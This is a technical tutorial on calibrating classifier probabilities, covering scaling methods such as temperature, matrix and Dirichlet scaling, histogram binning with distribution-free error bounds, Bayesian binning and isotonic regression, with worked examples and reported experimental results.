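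If the variances differ, the log-odds also contain a term in z². Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) therefore added this term to Platt scaling in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*. Across 2,184 experiments on tabular data, the quadratic version lowered the average log loss by 0.018, compared with 0.015 for the linear one. They also note that many pairs of distributions other than bell curves give linear log-odds.

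### Beta calibration

Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, replaced the bell curves with beta distributions, which describe quantities between 0 and 1. This gives a correction with three parameters:

p′ = sigmoid(a·log p − b·log(1 − p) + c), with a, b ≥ 0

If a = b, this is Platt scaling on the logit. If a and b differ, the correction can adjust low and high probabilities differently. When p is small, log(1 − p) is nearly zero, so a has much more effect than b, and the reverse is true when p is close to 1. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a prediction of 0.01 stays at 0.01, but 0.99 falls to 0.91.

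On the logit scale, beta calibration's correction is roughly two straight lines that always meet at p = 0.5. Kängsepp and colleagues show a case where the true curve also had two long straight pieces but bent elsewhere, and beta calibration missed both pieces. Fitting beta calibration is no harder than fitting Platt scaling, since it amounts to a logistic regression on log p and −log(1 − p). To keep the coefficients a and b positive, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) writes them as exponentials and optimizes the exponents.

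### Temperature scaling

*Temperature scaling* has a single parameter and works for any number of classes. It divides all the logits by a temperature T > 0 before the softmax:

p = softmax(z/T)

Here is the result for an image with logits of 4, 2 and 1:

| Temperature | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 1 (no correction) | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

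A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and a very high one makes all classes equally likely. A temperature below 1 raises the confidence.

Suppose the calibration set consists of ten images with these logits, of which six belong to class 1, three to class 2 and one to class 3. The average log loss is 1.07 without a correction, 0.91 at T = 2 and 0.93 at T = 3. To find the minimum, write β = 1/T. The derivative of the average loss with respect to β is

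(average logit expected under the corrected probabilities) − (average logit of the correct class)

The correct classes have an average logit of 0.6·4 + 0.3·2 + 0.1·1 = 3.1. The uncorrected probabilities imply an average of 3.65, which is too high, so the network is overconfident. At T = 2 the implied average falls to 3.12, and it matches 3.1 at about T = 2.05.

The derivative never falls as β rises, so repeatedly halving an interval finds where it is zero. Berta and colleagues use 30 halvings in *Rethinking Early Stopping*. If every calibration example is classified correctly, the best temperature is zero, which would give every later prediction 100% confidence. They prevent this by mixing in a uniform distribution with weight 1/(n + 1).

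Details like these matter. The original code by Guo and colleagues sometimes failed to converge. In the multiclass tabular experiments of Berta and colleagues, that code raised the average log loss by 0.028, while the halving method lowered it by 0.015. The code has since been fixed.

Dividing by T never changes which logit is largest, so temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class or the accuracy. With three or more classes, it can still change which of two images has the higher confidence. At T = 1, logits of (2, 1.5, −10) give a confidence of 0.62 and logits of (2, 0.9, 0.9) give 0.60, but at T = 0.5 these become 0.73 and 0.82.

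Temperature scaling has only one parameter, but in the experiments of Guo and colleagues it reduced the ECE of the 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%. However, it can't correct errors that differ between classes. In the example with ten images, the corrected probabilities for classes 2 and 3 are 0.23 and 0.14, while the actual frequencies are 0.3 and 0.1. Any temperature that raises the first probability also raises the second.

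### Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling

Two extensions of Platt scaling treat classes differently. *Vector scaling* gives each class its own multiplier v_k and shift b_k, so its corrected logits are v_k·z_k + b_k. *Matrix scaling* computes Wz + b, where W is a full K × K matrix, so the logit for "cat" can also affect the corrected probability of "dog". The number of parameters grows quickly:

| Method | Parameters | 10 classes | 100 classes | 1,000 classes |
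|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector | 2K | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix | K(K + 1) | 110 | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Matrix scaling, which fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 calibration images, increased the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 25.49%. Vector scaling achieved an ECE of 1.32%, but its multipliers were nearly equal, so it was practically the same as temperature scaling.

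Another flaw of both methods is that adding the same number to every logit can change the corrected probabilities, even though it doesn't change the softmax probabilities. For example, logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give class 1 a softmax probability of 88%, but vector scaling with multipliers of 1 and 0.5 and no shifts gives corrected probabilities of 88% and 99.9%. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) recommend using the log-probabilities as input, which removes the arbitrary offset. Berta and colleagues found in *CalArena* that this was never significantly worse than using the raw logits.

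*Dirichlet calibration*, introduced in *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Perello Nieto and colleagues, 2019), is matrix scaling on log-probabilities. It is usually fitted with a penalty on the shifts and the off-diagonal entries of W to limit overfitting.

Vector, matrix and Dirichlet scaling can change the predicted class. Kirscher and colleagues show that a correction of the form Wz + b reduces to temperature scaling if it must preserve every prediction.

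### Structured matrix scaling

*Structured matrix scaling*, by Berta and colleagues, is designed to use the extra parameters only when the data support them. It first applies temperature scaling and then corrects the resulting log-probabilities with a matrix

W = I + diag(v) + M

and a shift vector b. I is the identity matrix, v adjusts each class's multiplier, and M contains only off-diagonal entries. Including the temperature, there are K(K + 1) + 1 parameters. Fitting minimizes the average log loss plus a penalty:

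(K/n)·‖b‖² + (K/n)·‖v‖² + (K(K − 1)/n)·‖M‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. When b, v and M are all zero, the result is plain temperature scaling. Moving a parameter away from zero costs something, so the optimizer does it only if the fit improves by more than the penalty. The off-diagonal entries are the most numerous and carry the largest penalty. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, setting one of them to 0.1 adds 0.02 to the loss. With ten classes, it adds only 0.0002. The penalties also shrink as n grows, so a larger calibration set allows a more complicated correction. Temperature scaling comes first because the same change in W has a larger effect on large logits, and a fixed penalty would otherwise be too weak for some networks and too strong for others.

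The changes in test log loss on CIFAR-100 show the effect:

| Method | ResNet-110 | LeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −0.602 | −0.134 |
| Vector, no penalty | −0.598 | −0.266 |
| Matrix, no penalty | +35.361 | +8.204 |
| Dirichlet | +0.400 | +0.166 |
| Structured matrix | −0.608 | −0.273 |

The structured method gained little over temperature scaling on the ResNet but doubled the improvement on the older LeNet. The comparison puts Dirichlet calibration at a disadvantage, since Berta and colleagues used one fixed penalty for it to save time, while its inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset. They didn't test the structured matrix on ImageNet, where it would need over a million parameters. A version without M worked there but was only 0.002 better than temperature scaling on both networks.

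### One correction per class

Another way to handle many classes is *one-versus-rest*, which fits a separate two-class correction to the probability p_k of each class k, with the label 1 if the example belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The K corrected probabilities usually don't add up to one, so the last step is to divide each by their sum.

That division can undo the corrections. Suppose a model gives half of all images output A and the other half output B:

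| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |
| True frequencies | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| After one correction per class | 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.6 |
| After dividing by the sum | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.55 |

Class 1 always has a predicted probability of 0.6 but an overall frequency of 0.4, so its correction turns 0.6 into 0.4. The corrections for the other two classes give the true frequencies exactly. The third row is therefore perfectly classwise calibrated, but its probabilities sum to 0.9 and 1.1. Dividing by these sums makes all six probabilities wrong.

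The sums differ from one because each correction uses only its own class's probability, so it gives the same result for outputs A and B. If you only need separate class probabilities, you can skip the division. One-versus-rest also leaves each correction with few positive examples, only 25 if there are 1,000 equally common classes and 25,000 calibration images. Methods that correct all classes together avoid both problems, and in *CalArena* they did clearly better when there were many classes.

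### How many examples scaling needs

Kumar and colleagues state that a scaling method needs on the order of 1/ε² examples to reach a calibration error of ε, provided that its family contains a function that good. A short calculation for temperature scaling with two classes shows why. Suppose some multiplier β gives the true frequencies p = sigmoid(βz). In large samples, the fitted multiplier has a variance of 1/(n·E[p(1 − p)z²]), and an error of δ in the multiplier changes a probability by about p(1 − p)z·δ. The expected squared error of the probabilities is therefore

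E[p²(1 − p)²z²] / (n·E[p(1 − p)z²]) ≤ 1/(4n)

because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4. An ℓ2 calibration error of 0.01 takes about 2,500 examples. With d parameters the bound becomes d/(4n), so Platt scaling needs about 5,000. A correction that estimates a separate frequency for each of 15 bins has 15 parameters and needs up to 37,500.

All of this depends on the assumed shape. If that shape is wrong, more data only brings the fit closer to the best function in the family, which may still be poor. The model from the previous section outputs 0.62 where the true frequency is 0.82, and 0.68 where it is 0.48. With unlimited data, temperature scaling gives T = 1.4 and outputs 0.59 and 0.63. The average error falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, because no temperature can reverse the order of the two outputs.

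The user may not notice such errors, since a binned ECE can hide them. No correction with continuous outputs can have a guarantee that holds for every data distribution, which is the main argument for binning.

### When to stop training

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta et al.) recommends choosing the network with the lowest refinement error, rather than the lowest validation loss, and then calibrating it, because calibrating afterwards can remove calibration error but not refinement error.

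Refinement error is the loss that remains after the best possible correction. That correction is unknown, so the method uses temperature scaling instead. After each pass through the training data, it fits a temperature on the validation set and records the validation loss after scaling. When training ends, it keeps the version of the network with the lowest recorded loss.

They trained two networks on CIFAR-100 ten times each and applied temperature scaling at the end in every case. Choosing by the corrected loss instead of the ordinary one reduced the test log loss from 1.015 to 0.983 for a ResNet-18 and from 0.798 to 0.771 for a WideResNet. Accuracy hardly changed. Choosing by the corrected loss also helped on CIFAR-10, but choosing by validation accuracy was about as good. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the gain was negligible.

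The method adds little computation because fitting a temperature is fast. It is less reliable with a small validation set, where the lowest corrected loss may be partly due to chance. It also counts any miscalibration that temperature scaling can't remove as refinement error.

### Fitting the correction during training

*Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) skips the separate calibration stage. It adds the correction to the network as an extra layer and trains both together on the training set with the ordinary log loss. The only change is that the correction has a lower learning rate than the rest of the network. In the simplest version, the network's own final layer serves as the correction, so no extra layer is needed.

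They argue that many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and that fixing one set before calibration may rule out another that would be easier to calibrate. The lower learning rate lets the network adapt as the correction changes.

For a ResNet-101 trained from scratch, the results were as follows:

| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
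|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling afterwards | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Slower final layer | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |

On CIFAR-100 the joint method was far better, but part of its lower loss came from higher accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it only tied with temperature scaling, and ordinary matrix scaling after training was better than both, with a loss of 0.28. With a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the slower final layer again tied with temperature scaling, at a log loss of 0.76, and matrix scaling reached 0.74.

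In principle, the joint method doesn't remove the usual problem with fitting a correction to training images, since both parts minimize the same loss on the same images. Any benefit must come from how the parameters change during training, and Kalampalikis and colleagues acknowledge that their updates aren't guaranteed to find the best solution. The method doesn't need separate labels to fit the correction, but you still need held-out data to choose the extra learning rate and check the result.

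## Histogram binning and its guarantee

*Histogram binning* replaces the smooth correcting function with a step function and assumes nothing about the shape of the correction. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, introduced it in 2001 with uniform-mass bins, which hold equal numbers of calibration examples:

1. Run the frozen network on the n calibration examples and sort them by score.
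2. Cut the sorted list into B groups of equal size, and note the scores where the cuts fall.
3. Compute the share of positive examples in each group.
4. For every later input, find the bin that contains its score and output that bin's share.

With many classes, you can bin the confidence and count correct predictions as positive. Here are 14 invented examples in three bins:

| Bin | Scores | Labels | Output |
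|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.18, 0.24 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.37, 0.45, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 | 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.85, 0.91, 0.96, 0.99 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 |

The cuts are at 0.24 and 0.74. Later inputs with scores of 0.80 and 0.97 both get an output of 0.75.

Zadrozny and Elkan tested histogram binning on the records of 96,367 past donors to a charity, about 5% of whom gave again when asked. A letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation times its expected size exceeded $0.68. Their classifier was naive Bayes, which treats the input's attributes as independent and usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Choosing whom to write to from its raw probabilities made a profit of $9,531, less than the $10,560 from writing to everyone. Calibrating the probabilities with ten bins raised the profit to $14,642.

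They filled the bins with the classifier's own training examples. They considered this safe for naive Bayes but recommended separate data for most other methods.

### What "distribution-free" means

A calibration guarantee has a tolerance ε and a failure probability α. Write h(X) for the corrected output. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α over the random choice of calibration set,

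|E[Y | h(X) = r] − r| ≤ ε for every output r

The guarantee is *distribution-free*, meaning it holds for every classifier and every distribution of inputs and labels. It still requires the calibration examples and later cases to be independent draws from the same distribution. Platt scaling has no such guarantee, because it assumes that the function mapping scores to probabilities has a particular shape.

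### Why smooth corrections can't have this guarantee

Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) concluded in *Distribution-free binary classification* that a method can have a distribution-free guarantee with a tolerance that shrinks to zero only if it outputs at most countably many values, meaning values you could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any finite set of bins qualifies, but the continuous range from 0 to 1 doesn't. In their revised paper, they prove the result for one-to-one corrections, such as Platt, temperature and beta scaling, and conjecture that it also holds for other parametric methods with continuous outputs.

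The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a one-to-one correction had such a guarantee. For a new case, the interval from h(X) − ε to h(X) + ε would then contain the true frequency at that case's score with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution.
2. Take any distribution with continuous scores and draw a pool of a trillion examples from it. Picking examples at random from this pool is a second distribution. No two examples in the pool share a score, so each score always comes with the same label, and the true frequency at that score is the label itself, 0 or 1. The interval therefore has to contain the label.
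3. A few thousand picks from the pool will almost never include the same example twice, so they look exactly like draws from the original distribution. The interval must therefore contain the label under the original distribution too.
4. Now let every label in the original distribution be a coin toss. The interval contains the true frequency of 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and the label with probability at least 1 − α. It contains both with probability at least 1 − 2α, and then it is at least 0.5 wide.

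The average width is therefore at least 0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α, regardless of the number of calibration examples. With α = 0.1 the bound is 0.4, so ε is at least 0.2.

Binning avoids the problem because many examples share each output. Even in the pool of a trillion, a bin contains billions of examples, some with each label. A few hundred picks from the bin are enough to estimate the average label.

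In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) proved more generally that if a method's ECE goes to zero for every distribution, its outputs must concentrate on relatively few values, even if the correction isn't one-to-one.

The pool is an unusual distribution because neighbouring scores have unrelated labels. With a real network, the true frequency usually changes gradually with the score, and a smooth correction can then work well. But step 3 shows that no calibration set of realistic size can confirm this, so it remains an assumption.

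Another response is to ask for less than a small ECE. Rossellini and colleagues propose the *cutoff calibration error*, the largest value of

|E[(Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in I}]|

over all intervals I, where 1{…} is 1 if the output lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. The Kuiper measure estimates essentially this quantity, and it works for continuous outputs. Suppose that a false alarm costs τ, a missed case costs 1 − τ, and you act whenever the output is at least τ. If the cutoff calibration error is δ, no non-decreasing correction could lower your expected cost by more than 2δ. This leaves out rules like carrying an umbrella only if the forecast is between 20% and 50%, which nobody would use anyway. However, Rossellini and colleagues also found a distribution for which Platt scaling doesn't bring even this weaker error to zero with unlimited data.

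### A bound for every bin

Gupta and Ramdas proved a distribution-free guarantee for histogram binning with uniform-mass bins. If n is at least 2B, then with probability at least 1 − α the output of every bin is within

ε = √(ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)))

of the bin's true frequency, where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. The ECE and the ℓ2 error are then also at most ε, because neither can exceed the largest gap.

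The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. If m labels are independent draws with the same true frequency, the probability that their average differs from that frequency by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²). With a single bin, 150 examples are enough for the average to be within 0.1 of the true frequency with 90% probability.

With several bins, Hoeffding's inequality requires the labels in each bin to be independent draws from that bin. This is easy to show if you set the bin boundaries with one half of the calibration set and fill the bins with the other half. Zadrozny and Elkan used the same examples for both, so the boundaries depend on the examples in the bins, and it isn't obvious that the inequality still applies.

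Gupta and Ramdas solved this with a property of *order statistics*, the scores sorted from lowest to highest. Once you know that the fifth-lowest of the 14 scores above is 0.24, the four lower scores are distributed like new, independent draws from the part of the distribution below 0.24. The same is true of the scores between two bin boundaries, so the labels in each bin are independent draws with that bin's true frequency.

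The examples on the boundaries are the exception, so Gupta and Ramdas leave out those examples' labels. This removes B − 1 labels instead of half the calibration set. In the small example, leaving out the labels at 0.24 and 0.74 changes the three outputs from 0.20, 0.60 and 0.75 to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. With hundreds of examples per bin, the change is negligible. Keeping the boundary labels, as the original method does, increases the bound by 1/⌊n/B⌋.

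Each bin now has at least ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 labels. The probability that at least one of B bins misses by more than ε is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (the *union bound*), so it is at most

2B·exp(−2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)ε²)

Setting this equal to α and solving for ε gives the formula.

The argument still holds if the bin boundaries depend on the scores, but not if they depend on the labels. Methods that also use the labels to choose the bins, such as isotonic regression or Bayesian averaging over many binnings, need a different proof.

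### Choosing the number of bins

For n = 5,000 and α = 0.1, the guarantees are as follows:

| Bins | Examples per bin | ε for every bin at once | ε for one new case | Upper bound on expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.048 | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 500 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.110 | 0.078 | 0.045 |

The fourth column comes from a weaker guarantee. If you draw a calibration set and then one new case, the output for that case is within ε of its bin's true frequency with 90% probability. This needs no union bound, so ln(2/α) replaces ln(2B/α). But it allows one bin in ten to be off by more than ε every time, which matters if that bin contains the patients at highest risk. The last column, √(B/(2n)), bounds the ECE averaged over calibration sets. Both results require every bin to have a different output, and adding a tiny random number to each output ensures this.

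Fewer bins always give a better bound, but a single bin outputs the base rate for everyone. Gupta and Ramdas suggest fixing α at 0.1, or 0.01 in a highly sensitive field, and then choosing B by eye from a graph of ε against B. They give three examples:

| Calibration examples | Suggested bins | ε at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 | 22 | 0.06 |

A lower α costs little. With 5,000 examples and ten bins, reducing α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises ε only from 0.073 to 0.087.

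*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (Sun, Song and Hero, 2023) offers a less subjective rule. It adds the squared calibration error to the squared error from giving every input in a bin the same output. With B bins and n examples, the bound on the first error grows roughly like B/n, and the bound on the second shrinks like 1/B². The sum of the bounds is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of n, so eight times as much data justifies twice as many bins. Starting from five bins at 1,000 examples, this rule gives 14 bins at 20,000, while Gupta and Ramdas suggest 22.

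The rule isn't distribution-free, because it assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises, and that between any two scores it rises by at most K times the share of inputs with scores between them. It also gives no starting point, because that depends on K, which is unknown. Van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, suggest choosing the number of bins by cross-validation instead.

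If you choose B by comparing results on the calibration labels, the bound for a single B no longer applies. A simple solution is to divide α by the number of values you try. With three candidates, ε for ten bins rises from 0.073 to 0.080. Choosing B from the formula needs no adjustment, since the formula doesn't use the labels.

### The credit-default experiment

Gupta and Ramdas tested the bound on records of 30,000 credit-card customers, predicting who would default. They trained a logistic regression on 10,000 records and fitted Platt scaling on another 5,000. From the remaining 15,000 they drew a calibration set and a test set of 5,000, and repeated this a hundred times, always with ten bins.

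They compared the original method with a split version, which uses half of the calibration set to place the bins and the other half to fill them. With 1,000 calibration examples, the original method put 79% of test predictions within 0.05 of the observed frequency, and the split version put 63% within that range. The original method needed 500 examples to bring 90% of predictions within 0.1, while the split version needed 1,000.

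The theoretical requirements for ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1 were much further apart:

| Guarantee | Calibration examples required |
|---|---|
| Older bound for the split version | 17,500 |
| New bound, every bin at once | 2,900 |
| New bound, one new case | about 1,500 |

The figure of 17,500 is optimistic because it assumes that a constant in the older proof could be lowered from its proven value of 2,000 to 100. With the proven value, placing the bins would take about 166,000 examples, not counting those needed to fill them.

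The new bound for a single new case closely matched the observed results with 3,000 and 7,000 calibration examples. At 7,000, the observed gaps were slightly larger than the bound because noise in the 5,000-example test set inflates them. Equal-width bins and isotonic regression did well on average but failed when every bin had to be accurate, because some of their bins contained few examples. With 1,000 calibration examples, fitting a curve and then binning its output worked better than plain binning.

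The experiment used one dataset and a simple classifier whose scores Platt scaling had already corrected. The bound also applies to neural networks, but the experiment doesn't show how close their results would come to it.

### How histogram binning fails

**Too few examples per bin.** With one example per bin, every output is 0 or 1, which fits the calibration set perfectly but is useless. Van der Laan and Alaa describe *Venn calibration*, which shows how uncertain a bin's estimate is. It adds the new case to the calibration set, once as a negative and once as a positive, and reports both resulting probabilities. If three of the four examples in a bin are positive, these are 3/5 = 0.60 and 4/5 = 0.80. The probability that uses the case's actual label is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration sets, but that label is unknown. With 375 positives out of 500, the two probabilities differ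 by only 0.002.

Rare events need especially large bins, because ε is an absolute error. A tolerance of 0.05 may be acceptable for a probability of 0.5, but it is almost useless for a disease that affects 1% of patients. Gupta and colleagues give a bound that uses the variance of the labels in each bin, which is small when nearly all the labels are the same. With ten bins of 5,000 examples each, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.023 in a bin where 1% of examples are positive. The variance-based bound reduces this to 0.008, which is still nearly as large as the probability itself.

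**Tied scores.** The proof assumes that no two scores are equal, but a confident network may round thousands of outputs to exactly 1. If several boundaries fall among these ties, some bins will be empty and another will be far too large. Gupta and Ramdas add a tiny random number to every score, during both calibration and use, which spreads tied inputs randomly over the bins. They suggest a size of about 10⁻²⁰, but adding this to a score near 1 changes nothing in double-precision arithmetic. It is safer to attach a random number to each example and use it only to order ties. Two inputs with the same score can then get different calibrated probabilities.

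**Lost ranking.** All inputs in a bin get the same probability, so the output can't rank them. With ten bins, the charity's most promising 10% of donors all look equally likely to give. To write to only 1% of donors, it would need the original scores, so these should be stored alongside the binned outputs. Merging different scores can also worsen the Brier score. If the observed share happens to be lower in one bin than in the bin below it, binning reverses the order of the two groups.

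The guarantee assumes that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose 5,000 scans come from 500 patients, and each patient's ten scans have the same label and nearly the same score. The calibration set then contains little more information than 500 independent scans, for which ε with ten bins is 0.23, compared with 0.073 for 5,000. Using one scan per patient makes the bound valid, but with n = 500. If the model is used on a different patient population from the one in the calibration set, the guarantee doesn't apply.

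Collecting labels until the result looks good also invalidates the bound, because n then depends on the data. Gupta and colleagues prove a version that holds for every sample size at once, but its margin is much wider. With ten bins, 500 labels per bin and α = 0.1, the margin is about 0.28 in a bin where half the labels are positive. Fixing n before collecting labels is therefore better when possible.

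## Letting the data choose the bins: Bayesian binning and isotonic regression

The output of histogram binning depends on the number of bins and their boundaries. In the previous section's 14 invented examples, a score of 0.45 gets an output of 0.60 with three bins, but 0.29 with two bins of seven examples each. The best number of bins depends on how the true frequency changes with the score, which nobody knows in advance. Several methods therefore use the calibration data to choose the bins.

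### Bayesian Binning into Quantiles

Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, average over binnings with different numbers of bins instead of choosing one. In their method, BBQ, each candidate binning divides the calibration examples equally among its bins. With n calibration examples, the number of bins runs from ∛n/10 to 10·∛n, so 1,000 examples give 100 candidates, with 1 to 100 bins. They chose the cube root based on theoretical results for equal-width bins, and they conjecture that it also suits bins with equal numbers of examples.

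A candidate's weight depends on how well it predicts the calibration labels. BBQ treats the true frequency in each bin b as unknown and gives it a Beta prior, a distribution over the values from 0 to 1, with parameters

α_b = (2/B) · c_b and β_b = (2/B) · (1 − c_b)

where c_b is the midpoint of the bin's range of scores. This has the same effect as adding 2/B imaginary examples to the bin, a share c_b of them positive. If the bin contains m_b positive and n_b negative examples, the probability of all the labels under the candidate, averaged over the possible frequencies, is the *marginal likelihood*

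Π_b [Γ(2/B) / Γ(m_b + n_b + 2/B)] · [Γ(m_b + α_b) / Γ(α_b)] · [Γ(n_b + β_b) / Γ(β_b)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. You can get the same number without gamma functions by predicting the labels in each bin one at a time. After m positives among the first N examples, the predicted probability of another positive is (m + α_b)/(N + 2/B). The marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities given to the labels that actually occurred.

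All candidates have the same prior probability, so each one's weight is its marginal likelihood divided by the sum over all candidates. The final prediction averages the candidates' outputs, (m_b + α_b)/(m_b + n_b + 2/B), using these weights.

Six examples with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1 can be placed in a single bin or in two bins that meet at 0.5. With a single bin, α and β are both 1, and the predicted probabilities of the six labels are, in order, 1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7. With two bins, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.875 and 0.083 in the lower bin and 0.75, 0.875 and 0.917 in the upper one.

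| | One bin | Two bins | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | 0.0095 | 0.0329 | |
| Weight | 0.22 | 0.78 | |
| Output for a score of 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Output for a score of 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Extra bins raise the marginal likelihood only if the mix of labels differs between them. If each half contained two positives and one negative, the single bin would get 82% of the weight. BBQ therefore needs no separate penalty on the number of bins.

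Averaging has two drawbacks. With 1,000 calibration examples, the average can take hundreds of different values, because it changes at every candidate's bin boundaries. Patel, Beluch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning*, point out that this makes the average's ECE as hard to estimate as that of a scaling method. An average of calibrated predictions also needn't be calibrated. Suppose one candidate outputs 0.5 for everyone, another outputs 0.1 and 0.9 for two equally large groups, and both match the true frequencies. With equal weights, the average outputs 0.3 and 0.7, which are both wrong. More labels would soon move nearly all the weight to the second candidate, so this is mainly a problem with small calibration sets.

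An earlier method, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014), averaged over all possible binnings, including those with unequal numbers of examples.

### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression uses the labels to place the bin boundaries and has no settings to choose. It assumes that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Among all corrections with this property, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The same correction also makes the labels most likely, according to *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012). Zadrozny and Elkan proposed isotonic regression for calibration in *Transforming classifier scores into accurate multiclass probability estimates* (2002).

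The *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm* finds the solution:

1. Sort the examples by score and give each its own bin, with its label as the output.
2. Starting from the lowest score, find the first bin whose output is higher than the next bin's.
3. Merge the two bins and use their average label as the output.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no output is higher than the next.

Here is the algorithm on eight invented examples:

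| Score | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.15 and 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 0.45 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Merge 0.70 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Add 0.60 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The result is four bins of different sizes, and each output is the share of positives in its bin.

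Isotonic regression loses refinement if the true frequency sometimes falls as the score rises. For example, the model from earlier sections outputs 0.62 where the true frequency is 0.82, and 0.68 where it is 0.48. With plenty of data, isotonic regression merges the two outputs into 0.65, which is perfectly calibrated but no longer separates the two groups. van der Laan and Alaa cite a proof that the squared calibration error of isotonic regression shrinks like n^(−2/3), whether or not the frequency rises with the score. Histogram binning with about ∛n bins has the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor, but someone has to choose the number of bins. *Binary classifier calibration using an ensemble of piecewise linear regression models* (2022) relaxes the assumption that the frequency rises with the score by combining several "near-isotonic" fits.

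A more common problem is overfitting at the ends. In the example, the output of 1 for a score of 0.95 is based on a single label. Whenever the calibration example with the highest score is positive, the top output is exactly 1, and a later negative case with such a score causes an infinite log loss. This happened with all six classifiers calibrated on 1,000 census records in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015). One of the paper's reviewers suggested adding two dummy examples, a negative above all the scores and a positive below them. With only eight real examples, this leaves just two outputs, 0.4 and 0.6, but with thousands it should mostly affect the two ends.

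### The 2015 comparison

Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues compared BBQ with histogram binning, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. They first used artificial data, with 1,000 examples for training and calibration and 1,000 for testing. The classifiers were a linear support vector machine, which could not separate the two classes because no straight line could, and a quadratic one, which suited the problem. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one.

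| | Linear: AUC | Linear: ECE | Quadratic: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Histogram binning | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Platt scaling | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

An AUC of 0.50 is no better than chance, but the linear classifier's scores still contained information about the class. The true frequency of the positive class rose and fell as the score increased, and binning could follow it because, unlike isotonic regression, it doesn't have to preserve the order of the scores. Isotonic regression's ECE of 0.35 is still hard to explain, since its outputs should be roughly calibrated even when the order is wrong.

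They then used 30 real datasets and three classifiers: logistic regression, support vector machines and naive Bayes. For all three, BBQ had a significantly better average rank than every other method on the ECE and on the largest gap in any bin. On the square root of the Brier score, it beat histogram binning and Platt scaling but did not differ significantly from isotonic regression. The Brier score result deserves more weight because the ECE does not measure refinement. None of the three classifiers was a deep network, and smooth corrections did better than binning in the much larger *CalArena*.

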